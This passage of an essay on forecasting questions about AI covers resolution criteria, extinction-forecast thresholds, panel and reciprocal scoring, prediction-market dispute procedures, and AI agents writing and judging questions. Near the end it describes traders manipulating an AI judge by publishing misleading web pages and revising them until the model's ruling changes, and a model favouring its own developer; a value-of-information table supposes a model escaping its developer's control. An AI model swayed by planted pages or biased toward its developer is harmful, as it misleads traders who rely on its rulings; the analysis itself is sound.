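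| Use | By what multiple will the share of work hours assisted by generative AI grow between the last quarters of 2026 and 2030? |
| Adoption | Will at least 50% of US businesses report using AI in any business function in the Census Bureau's last survey of 2028? |
| Automation | For 50 work tasks chosen in 2026, how many fewer paid human hours will employers use in 2031 for the same output, and how much of the fall will a named panel attribute to AI? |

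The 5% threshold would exclude a rebound like the one in 2021. The employment question covers people who have stopped looking for work, and its age range removes most of the effect of an aging population. Requiring record GDP rules out the depths of a recession but not a slow recovery. It would have given a yes in 2011, when US output had recovered from the financial crisis but employment had not. The questions on young workers and automation would help a reader distinguish a slow recovery from disruption caused by AI.

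Each question also needs a rule for revised data. For GDP, the question writer could use the government's third estimate for the final quarter of each year, published about three months after the year ends, and ignore later revisions. Forecasters then get an answer quickly, and anyone can check it in the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive, which keeps old versions of economic data.

When a question asks how much a figure will change, the starting and final figures should come from the same edition of the source. LEAP could have avoided most of its baseline problem by doing this. If researchers revise the baseline from 2% to 4.1%, a question about the multiple by which the figure grew would still compare two figures from the same edition.

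If an agency changes the wording of a survey question, the judge should keep using the old version for as long as the agency publishes it. If the agency asks both versions for a time, the judge can use the overlap to convert the new figures. Without an overlap, the judge should annul the forecasting question, because nobody can tell how much of a jump like the one from 10% to 17% is real.

The last rule is to wait for revised data when a result is close. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the first official estimate. The same release lowered the figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, 13 times that number. A judge deciding whether payrolls fell in November should therefore wait for the next annual revision.

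## What can be asked when the outcome cannot be checked directly?

The annual revision can clarify a doubtful payroll figure, but waiting doesn't help with some questions about AI. No later dataset can settle whether progress was "rapid", because that is a matter of judgement. Nobody can rerun an election without chatbots to see whether they changed the result. Most people who forecast events in 2100 will be dead by then, and if AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast. For outcomes like these, question writers need a substitute that a judge can observe, usually somebody's opinion.

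### How many survivors count as extinction?

The XPT asked about two levels of disaster. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. To count as an AI risk, AI had to be the cause: the extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause" this outcome. Hadshar gives the median forecasts:

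| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The threshold of 5,000 led forecasters to consider things that have little to do with AI. Several teams argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about 10,000, which is twice the threshold. If AI killed everyone except those tribes, the extinction question would still resolve "no". A very low forecast can therefore come from someone who trusts AI or from someone who only expects a few tribes to survive it.

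Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast gives the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people. The groups disagreed much more about the chance of a catastrophe, where their medians differed almost sixfold, than about whether anyone would survive one.

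The five-year window matters too. If AI killed 2% of humanity every year, it would never kill 10% within five years, but after 20 years a third of humanity would be dead.

Attribution is harder to define than a death toll. One XPT team worried that armed forces would use AI in strategic planning and make nuclear war more likely. A forecaster could reasonably attribute the deaths in such a war to AI, to nuclear weapons or to both. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, kept the threshold of 5,000 but required only that AI be "a proximate cause". Several things can each be a proximate cause, so a war launched on an AI's advice would probably count, though it probably would not if the criteria said "the main cause". Rivalry over AI that had damaged relations between two countries decades before the war would be too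 remote under either wording.

The superforecasters' forecasts for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, but they put the risk from all causes at 1%. These forecasts are medians, which don't have to sum to the median for the total, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey. Still, more than half of the 1% has no named cause, so a looser attribution rule could change the AI forecast substantially.

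People who disagree widely on one question can give much closer forecasts on a broader one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stays below 1 million or its yearly output stays below $1 trillion. The skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% by 2100, and the concerned group's was 20%. The researchers then extended the period to the next thousand years and added less extreme outcomes, such as misaligned AI halving the population or AI pushing human well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were then 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

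The researchers changed the time span and the outcomes together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is still nearly 20 times their original forecast. The wider list of outcomes therefore probably matters, unless the skeptics expect almost all of the danger to come late. They may well expect that, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

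Some forecasters may hardly notice the threshold. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) was 2%. Hadshar cites an older Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of people. That could leave 400 million survivors, 80,000 times the first question's threshold. The forecasters and the dates differ, but it would be surprising if both groups had thought hard about the number of survivors.

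### A panel of one

Panel resolution settles a question by the later judgement of a named group of people. The question writer names the panel, the date and the voting rule, and forecasters predict the verdict. They can score well by studying either AI or what the panelists already think about it.

An extreme example is the XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. But in the survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts likewise gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 25% chance that it would exist by 2070. Unless they answered the unrewarded survey carelessly, the forecasters must have expected Bostrom to use a less demanding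 definition than the survey's, or to announce AGI too early.

A single judge may also die before the question resolves, and Bostrom, for example, would be 127 in 2100. A larger panel solves this problem and averages out individual quirks, but it doesn't remove a bias that the members share. If the panelists also made forecasts on the question, they have a reason to vote for the answer they predicted. A panel of outsiders would remove that temptation, but a secret ballot wouldn't.

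### Experiments nobody ran

The answers to the Angry Birds and Montezuma's Revenge questions depend on whether anyone runs a test. Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers, partly to deal with this problem. Its example is the board game Othello. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done it. But if nobody built the Othello version, the prediction, read literally, is wrong.

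The council's solution is to ask whether the experts would be more than 95% confident of success if someone had attempted the task with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget. Forecasters then don't have to guess which projects will attract researchers, and can concentrate on what the technology makes possible.

The same council could judge whether a general AI system can explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Parallel Forecast also proposed that the council compare results on different versions of a benchmark, a problem LEAP now has with FrontierMath.

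The 95% bar introduces its own error. If the experts are 90% sure that the Othello program would have worked, the question still resolves no. The answer also depends heavily on the budget, because a task that is impossible for two students may be easy for a large company. And experts can be wrong about what existing technology can do, especially when nobody has tested it.

An organizer can measure that last problem by asking the council for verdicts on 20 cheap experiments and then paying someone to run them. If an experiment is cheap enough, the organizer should run it instead of asking the council. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, so a council's verdict on how it would have gone deserves much less trust than its verdict on Othello.

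### Predicting the other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what another group will forecast, so the organizer can score them as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for the outcome. The XPT used this method for all its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The method puts two panels in separate rooms and pays each for matching the other's median. If the members of one panel believe that the other is careful and unbiased, their best guess at its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposes using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes testing how well people predict which explanations others find insightful and which ways of reducing a risk others think would work.

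The incentive fails when forecasters expect the other group to be wrong. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, but expects the superforecasters' median to be 2%, should predict 2% to score well. In the XPT, the expert could still report 12% as a personal forecast, but the reciprocal score didn't reward the accuracy of that number. If an organizer collected only the prediction about the other group, the 12% would not be recorded.

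Two panels can also agree for bad reasons. If each expects the other to answer 5%, perhaps because a famous report gave that figure, both get perfect scores by answering 5%.

In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts (their "reciprocal score") were less worried about AI. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. For AI experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, although the best fifth was only five people. If skill at predicting others' forecasts is a sign of good judgement, these lower numbers deserve more weight.

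Superforecasters may have earned better reciprocal scores because they know each other's views. Hadshar points out that they did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. So readers will lower their estimate of the danger if they favor forecasters with good reciprocal scores, but have no reason to change it if they favor those with good short-run records. The case for the lower estimates is weak until someone shows that reciprocal scores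 predict accuracy over decades.

### Answers between yes and no

A judge who thinks AI probably caused a power cut could resolve the question to 70% instead of yes. The Brier score is then the squared gap between the forecast and 0.70, and a market contract pays 70 cents. Forecasters do best by stating the average of the probabilities the judge might declare.

Resolving a question to a probability works well if the judge has a good way to calculate it. If rain stops a baseball game in the seventh inning, for instance, the judge can look up how often teams with the same lead went on to win. But if the judge uses 50% to avoid complaints, someone who knows nothing about AI or power grids could get a perfect score on every hard case by answering 50%.

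The same method can make a question about the distant future resolve sooner. An author could ask about extinction by 2100 and resolve the question to the probability that a panel gives in 2040. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that alarming evidence will appear by 2040, and expects the panel to say 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The right forecast today is 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%. To do well, the forecaster has to predict what the evidence will be in 2040, which is useful, and also how the panel will react to it.

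But the method leaves out extinction before 2040, because no panel would then exist. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, and a surviving panel would say 2% for the remaining years. The true risk by 2100 is about 3%, but whenever forecasts are scored, a forecaster who said 2% scores better than one who said 3%. The question's author should ask about the years after 2040 separately and state that the answer assumes humanity survives until then.

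### A 23% chance of what?

In its first survey, LEAP used a panel and a number between 0 and 1 in the same question, and the researchers themselves then misdescribed what they had asked. The question presented three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help. AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
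- **Moderate progress:** The middle scenario, between the other two.
- **Rapid progress:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is typically about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

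The report presented the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that nobody had asked for a chance. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, a pseudonymous writer who took up the objection, found three different questions in the report:

| Where it appeared | Question |
|---|---|
| Main text | How likely is rapid progress? |
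| Footnote | How likely are the panelists to choose "rapid"? |
| The survey itself | What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? |

An example from titotal shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really was rapid, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The answer to the footnote's question is then

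0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

The survey's question is about a share of people, so the same rates can be read as shares. In a panel of 100, 90 people would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and 20 would choose it otherwise. The number would not be 23 or 36 in either case. The best answer depends on how the researchers score the gap between the predicted share and the actual one.

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
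|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.247 |

Squared error, which LEAP used, gives large misses extra weight, so the best answer is the mean of the two possible shares, 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 20% because the lower share is more likely. Neither answer matches the expert's actual belief, 23%.

Using squared error also resolves an objection that Bouchard illustrated with a volcano. Suppose LEAP had asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. Practically all of them will agree, so the result will be close to 0% or 100%. Under absolute error, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%. Under squared error, they should answer with their probabilities, 51% and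 49%. The institute's method therefore recovers a probability if the future panel is unanimous and right, and if respondents know how to answer such a question.

Probably few respondents answered the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, most of them about the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said that he had misread it. If respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, the average is 23%. If they answered the question as written, with the rates in the example, the average probability is about 4%, because (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.04. If they expected one panel member in ten to judge wrongly whether or not progress is rapid, it is about 16%.

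### The institute's reply

The researchers defended the question on three grounds. They can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. It also separates a stubborn expert's own view from his prediction of what the group will say. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own view reveals little, but he can still predict what his peers will say, and the researchers can reward him for being right. Finally, Karger said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so this problem did not affect them much.

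The first and last of these points are fair, and titotal accepts the rest of the report. The argument about Bob is weaker. A reader can't tell from an answer of 50% whether the forecaster thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel, or thinks the panelists will choose at random.

titotal suggests asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of panelists who would agree with them if progress really was rapid. The institute could score the answers about the panel, and readers would get the experts' own beliefs as well.

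By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but few readers want to know how many panelists will choose a scenario.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's separate objection that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Respondents had no option for stagnation, and in late 2025 Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Such an ambitious low scenario may have made fast progress seem normal. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already achieved that scenario. This reply explains how to answer the question, but not whether the list of options influenced the answers. To find out, LEAP would have to give some respondents a version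 with a stagnation scenario.

Bouchard also put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate covers the whole scenario, so AI could far exceed it in mathematics and still fall short because no household robot can load a dishwasher. Such uneven progress would make the 2030 vote hard to interpret, because panelists who agreed on every fact could still choose different scenarios if one cared most about mathematics and another about housework.

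### When is a panel's opinion good enough?

A panel is a good stand-in for a fact if nearly all its members would say yes when the event happens and nearly all would say no when it doesn't. A panel asked about the volcano would easily pass this test. In titotal's example, the panel says "rapid" in 36% of futures, but progress is rapid in only 0.207 / 0.361 ≈ 57% of those. A "not rapid" verdict would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

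The institute could estimate these rates before relying on a panel. It could write 30 short descriptions of imaginary worlds in 2030, some clearly rapid and others mixed, and have panelists label them independently. If the panelists disagree about many of them, they will probably disagree about the real 2030 too. In that case, the institute could split the question into parts, such as software, science and robots, and let the panel vote on each.

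For some questions, there may be no fact apart from informed opinion. Whether AI turns out to be as important as electricity depends on what people value, and a broad panel's judgment in 2040 may be as close to a right answer as anyone will get. The question's author should say that the forecast is about opinion, and should choose the panel as carefully as the wording, because AI researchers and nurses might judge the same outcome differently.

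## Who settles disputed questions?

Few forecasting questions come with a named panel to settle disputes about the answer. The website or exchange that hosts the question usually decides how to settle them, and the procedures differ a lot.

### How a ruling comes about

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. A forecaster who finds a gap in the criteria can tag them in a comment, and should do so early, because Metaculus asks for stronger evidence from people who first complain after the question has closed. They may clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning much, since that would hurt people who have already forecast. They resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, and annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. For a few especially important questions, the criteria name a Resolution Council of one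 or more people, whose decision determines how the question resolves.

On Manifold, the question's author, who usually makes the ruling, may also have bet on the answer.

Kalshi decides a contract's outcome by applying its terms to data from the source it names. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve. If the outcome is in doubt, the exchange can refer the question to its Outcome Review Committee. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook gives the committee 24 hours and full discretion, and makes its decision final. If nobody can determine whether the condition was met, Kalshi may pay both sides according to the last traded price. The exchange accepts liability for a trader's losses only if arbitrators find that it was grossly negligent, reckless or fraudulent.

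Polymarket leaves disputes to people who hold tokens in UMA, a blockchain system for establishing facts. The documentation of Polymarket describes these steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to put down the same amount and challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a challenge, someone makes a second proposal, which others can also challenge.
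4. After a second challenge, people post evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA token holders vote for about 48 hours. People with more tokens have more votes.

Proposers lose their $750 bond if they are wrong, but that is a weak deterrent. A trader with 100,000 "yes" contracts would collect $100,000 if the question were wrongly resolved "yes", so the system depends on somebody noticing a false proposal within two hours.

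Different procedures can settle the same question differently. In February 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl, where she danced but may not have sung. Polymarket decided that she had, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled the market at the last traded price, as Fortune (2026) reports. A "yes" contract therefore paid a dollar on Polymarket and 26 cents on Kalshi.

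### Who gains from the ruling?

Metaculus has no betting, so its administrators have no position to protect, although forecasters who argue with them may be competing for prize money. Kalshi forbids its employees to trade on the exchange. It collects fees whichever side wins, so its main interest is keeping traders' trust.

UMA's voters can have a direct financial stake in the disputes they decide. A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, summarized by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract being decided. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) describes a prominent voter, known as "Scout", who admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding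 positions in them.

Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for about half of the tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's finding that these wallets essentially always voted together and won. They may control the outcome, or most disputes may just have an obvious answer on which large holders agree. Either way, if they vote together in a close case, they would be very hard to outvote.

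### One leaderboard, several rules

Markets on which company has the best AI model can be hard to settle using the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, because the site publishes more than one ranking. The ranking with "style control" on adjusts the votes for features such as length and formatting, which can make an answer popular regardless of its content.

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules of a 2025 market that used the ranking with style control off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* covers a market a month later that used the ranking with style control on. Apart from the month, the titles differ only in using "best" or "top" and in the style control setting, which the September title adds in brackets. The two markets could easily have had different winners.

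CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 took first place on the leaderboard in August 2025. By December, style control was on by default, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. If that was already true in August, traders who saw GPT-5 in first place when they opened the site were looking at the wrong table for the August market. Foster McCoy may have made his $10,000 from this misreading. He only had to read the rules carefully before other traders corrected the price, and didn't need a dispute or a favorable ruling.

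The rules kept changing in 2026. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* settles the market by the leaderboard's "Score" column. Two weeks later, Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* uses the "Rank" column and breaks ties by score. This change has little effect on which model wins. The Arena has traditionally put a model below first place only if another model is clearly better, so the model with the highest score always shares first place and then wins the tie-break.

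A later change could matter more. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* excludes any model that the leaderboard labels "AutoEval", even if it has a rank. It also pays out on "Other" if the leaderboard disappears for good, so a trader who bet that an unlisted model would be the best could win because a website had closed.

The time of day when the leaderboard is checked can also decide a close race. Kalshi's contract uses the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Polymarket checks it at noon. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) uses roughly 5 p.m. If the leaderboard updated its scores at 11 a.m., Kalshi and Polymarket could pay out on different winners that day. Four days after the Good Judgment Open question opened, staff added a note naming the table they would use because the leaderboard's layout had changed.

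### Has OpenAI announced AGI?

Markets on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence avoid the problem of defining it, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an announcement. Here is how three sets of rules might apply to the September 2026 remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that he personally believed the company had reached AGI:

| Rules | What a yes requires | Likely ruling |
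|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 edition | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Disputed |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Probably no |
| Kalshi, any company | An official announcement explicitly states that the company has achieved AGI | No |

The first set of rules comes from Struct, the second from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and the third from Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. Under the Polymarket wording, traders holding "yes" could argue that a company's president is an official representative and that he was speaking to the press about a new product. Traders holding "no" could reply that he gave a personal opinion and left users to decide whether the model qualified. "No" is the better reading, because a company that wanted to announce AGI would not need its president to say "personally".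 Traders would have much less to argue about under the third set of rules, because it also excludes phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI".

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the rules of Polymarket's 2026 edition a "C" because they allow several sources but don't specify which one prevails. If newspapers widely reported that OpenAI had announced AGI and OpenAI denied it, the voters would have to choose which source to follow. In early June, about three months before Brockman's remark, the market price implied a 12% chance of a "yes" resolution.

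OpenAI can also gain from these markets' criteria in a way no exchange can prevent. Only OpenAI can make the announcement, so an employee who knows its press plans has a large advantage over someone who knows only what the model can do.

### Objections before any dispute

The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* drew complaints long before its deadline. It referred to Metaculus' question about weakly general AI but required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached. One trader called these experts biased and compared the rule to asking a car salesman how good the car is. The trader wrote, "I'd be interested in betting on something like this", but rejected the criterion.

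Another trader asked what would happen if nobody ran the Turing test but some experts thought a model would pass. The market's creator answered that the market would resolve yes only if the creator believed AI qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. The creator admitted this majority was a vague measure and promised to use common sense. A trader asked whether AI could qualify without beating Montezuma's Revenge and got no answer.

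The creator had also bet on no. They expected AI to deserve the title by the end of 2025, but doubted that the experts would recognize it. The bet was consistent with a high P(E), the chance of the event, because it depended on P(R), the chance of a yes resolution. But the bet also gave the judge an incentive to find that the experts disagreed.

Traders were also betting on different things. The one who bought "no" because of the Atari game was relying on Metaculus' criteria, but another pointed out that the creator would follow expert opinion instead. The market's 29% probability in March 2025 therefore combined doubts about AI, experts and the creator.

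### What expected rulings do to forecasts

When a dispute looks likely, forecasters have to predict how it will be settled as well as what will happen in the world. On 29 March 2026, the price of a Polymarket contract on whether Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken rose as high as 96.5%, although there were no new reports of a conversation. Barron's (2026) attributes the rise to a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote, who had announced a "yes" vote on Discord. Two voters also had positions in the market. The price that evening reflected the expected vote rather than new evidence that the two leaders had spoken.

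A small chance that the judge wrongly resolves a question as yes matters most when the event is unlikely. If an announcement of AGI has a 1% chance and the judge errs 2% of the time in either direction, a forecaster should give the question about a 3% chance of resolving yes.

The risk of a perverse ruling is concentrated in cases where both sides have something to argue, and traders don't add it to every price. Near the end of Polymarket's 2025 market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI, a "yes" cost 0.1 cents. Nobody could plausibly argue that the company had made the announcement, so traders saw almost no chance of a perverse ruling.

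Some people respond by not betting, like the Manifold trader who wouldn't accept the experts. If those people know more than average about AI, the market price won't reflect what they know. A specialist may reject criteria that a casual bettor finds only slightly vague, because the specialist can think of more ways for them to go wrong.

### The letter or the purpose?

A judge can follow the letter of the criteria, however odd the answer, or follow their evident purpose by asking what the author and the forecasters wanted to know. A nationalized Ford would have counted as a nationalized AI lab under the letter of the criteria, but not under their purpose.

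The best argument for resolving a question by its literal wording is that the wording is the only thing every forecaster had in common. People who read it carefully should not lose to people who guessed what the author meant. Strict reading also makes it harder for judges with a stake in the outcome to rule in their own favor. A UMA voter with a large position, for example, can do this much more easily if the vote is about what traders "really" meant.

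The best argument for judging a question by its purpose rather than its exact wording is that readers want a forecast of the event. No question writer can foresee every outcome, and a judge who enforces unintended details of the wording rewards people for finding loopholes. Forecasters then spend their time studying the rules, and readers learn less about AI from the probability. Polymarket's procedure partly reflects this view, since a clarification may add context but cannot change the question's fundamental intent.

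In real-money markets, it is usually safer to follow the letter of the resolution criteria, because the judges may have a stake in the outcome. The question's purpose is a better guide for a research survey such as LEAP, whose organizers have no bets on the answer and whose readers want to know about AI. LEAP's question on FrontierMath, a benchmark with a faulty answer key, is an example of a question better settled by its purpose.

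However, the literal wording of the criteria can't settle every case. A Polymarket contract with more than $200 million in trading asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit. Some traders called the outfit a suit, and others objected that it wasn't a matching set and had no tie. Both sides were following the literal wording but disagreed about what "suit" meant, and UMA's voters decided on "no".

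### How often do questions fail?

Bosse and colleagues put the annulment rate of their AI agents' questions at about 4%, compared with 8% for Metaculus, and present this as better than the human-written standard.

The agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer later. Keeping only the drafts with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers in January 2026. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 joined them for those.

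The human expert who checked 100 of these answers found four errors: one false yes, one false no, and two questions that the system should have annulled. The system was weakest at annulment. It annulled only 5 of 1,499 questions, while the expert's rate of 3 in 100 would have meant about 45. Claude made all five annulments. The Gemini agents would have made none, because they tended to trust a snippet from a search page without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

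The evidence that the agents write better questions than people is weak. With only 100 questions checked, the 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus' 8%. All of the agents' questions ended within about three months, while many on Metaculus run for years, so their sources have more time to disappear. When outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the agents' questions, they rated 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise too flawed to resolve. The system has probably matched Metaculus on short-term questions, which is still impressive given that it can write a thousand of them in a week.

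Disputes are much rarer than annulments. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket up to October 2025, or 0.4%, though many markets concern sports results or prices that leave little to dispute. Polymarket logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from the rules alone which events would be disputed. Half the events had been disputed, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and the researchers conclude that wording gives only a weak signal. But GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below half to be chance with 1,098 events. Reversing its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models, so the rules do contain some information about future disputes.

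### Should a model judge questions about AI companies?

A language model has no bets on the markets it judges, and it costs little to run. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had already settled, and told them to search only for information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's ruling in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and the search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%.

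The models were scored on agreement with UMA, so if voters with a stake in the outcome had pushed through a wrong ruling, a model would have received a point for matching it. The researchers don't report how many of the 259 markets resolved as no, so a reader can't tell how well a program that always answered "no" would have done.

Questions about AI companies add a conflict of interest. If Claude ruled on whether Anthropic had the best model, Claude's own developer would benefit from a yes. Training could push Claude toward that answer without anyone intending it, and traders who lost would suspect bias even if there was none. Bosse and colleagues' system would have a similar problem with a question about Google, because three of its four judges were Gemini models.

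Traders could also manipulate the judge. Anyone can run a public model before betting on its ruling, which makes rulings more predictable but also lets a trader publish a misleading web page, test whether it changes the model's ruling, and revise the page until it does. The Gemini agents' reliance on search snippets shows how this might work. Newer models are probably harder to mislead, but people would have far more reason to try if millions of dollars depended on the ruling.

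Leaderboard markets would be a reasonable place to start using AI judges, because the judge only has to read the right table. Most agents in 2025 struggled even with this when a page loaded its content after a click. By August 2026, Polymarket's rules linked directly to the table with style control off, which makes it easier for both models and people to find.

For harder cases, such as whether Brockman's remark was an announcement, an exchange could use models from several developers, excluding those of any developer the question concerns. It should publish the evidence each model used, and send the case to people with no position in the market if the models' answers differ or any answer is to annul the question. In Bosse and colleagues' test, a rule like this would have sent at least 131 of the 1,499 questions to a person. Reviewing 131 questions would take about 28 hours at the human expert's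 pace of 13 minutes per question.

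## Which criteria would serve alignment and governance planning?

A question can have clear criteria and an honest judge and still be useless to someone who has to make a decision. Before wording a question, its writer should ask what a planner would believe or do differently after learning the answer.

### What is an answer worth?

The value of information of a question is how much a person expects its answer to change their belief, or their decision, about something else. There are several formulas for it, and one follows from the Brier score. Let U be the event that the planner ultimately cares about, and C the event in a nearer question. The value of learning whether C happens is

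P(C)(P(U|C) − P(U))² + P(not C)(P(U|not C) − P(U))²

This is the average squared change in the planner's belief about U. It also equals the planner's expected improvement in Brier score on U.

Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2040 at 10% and can pay for forecasts on one of three questions. The numbers are invented. An answer that settled whether the disaster will happen would have a value of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the last column divides each value by 0.09.

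| Will this happen by the end of 2028? | Chance of a yes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Value | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores 95% on a certain benchmark | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| A model escapes its developer's control and does serious damage | 10% | 40% | 6.7% | 0.0100 | 11% |
| A model takes over a nuclear arsenal | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0006 | 0.7% |

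The benchmark question is the least useful of the three, even though its probability is 50%, because the official would learn little from either answer. A yes on the nuclear question would change the official's mind the most, but it is too unlikely to be worth waiting for.

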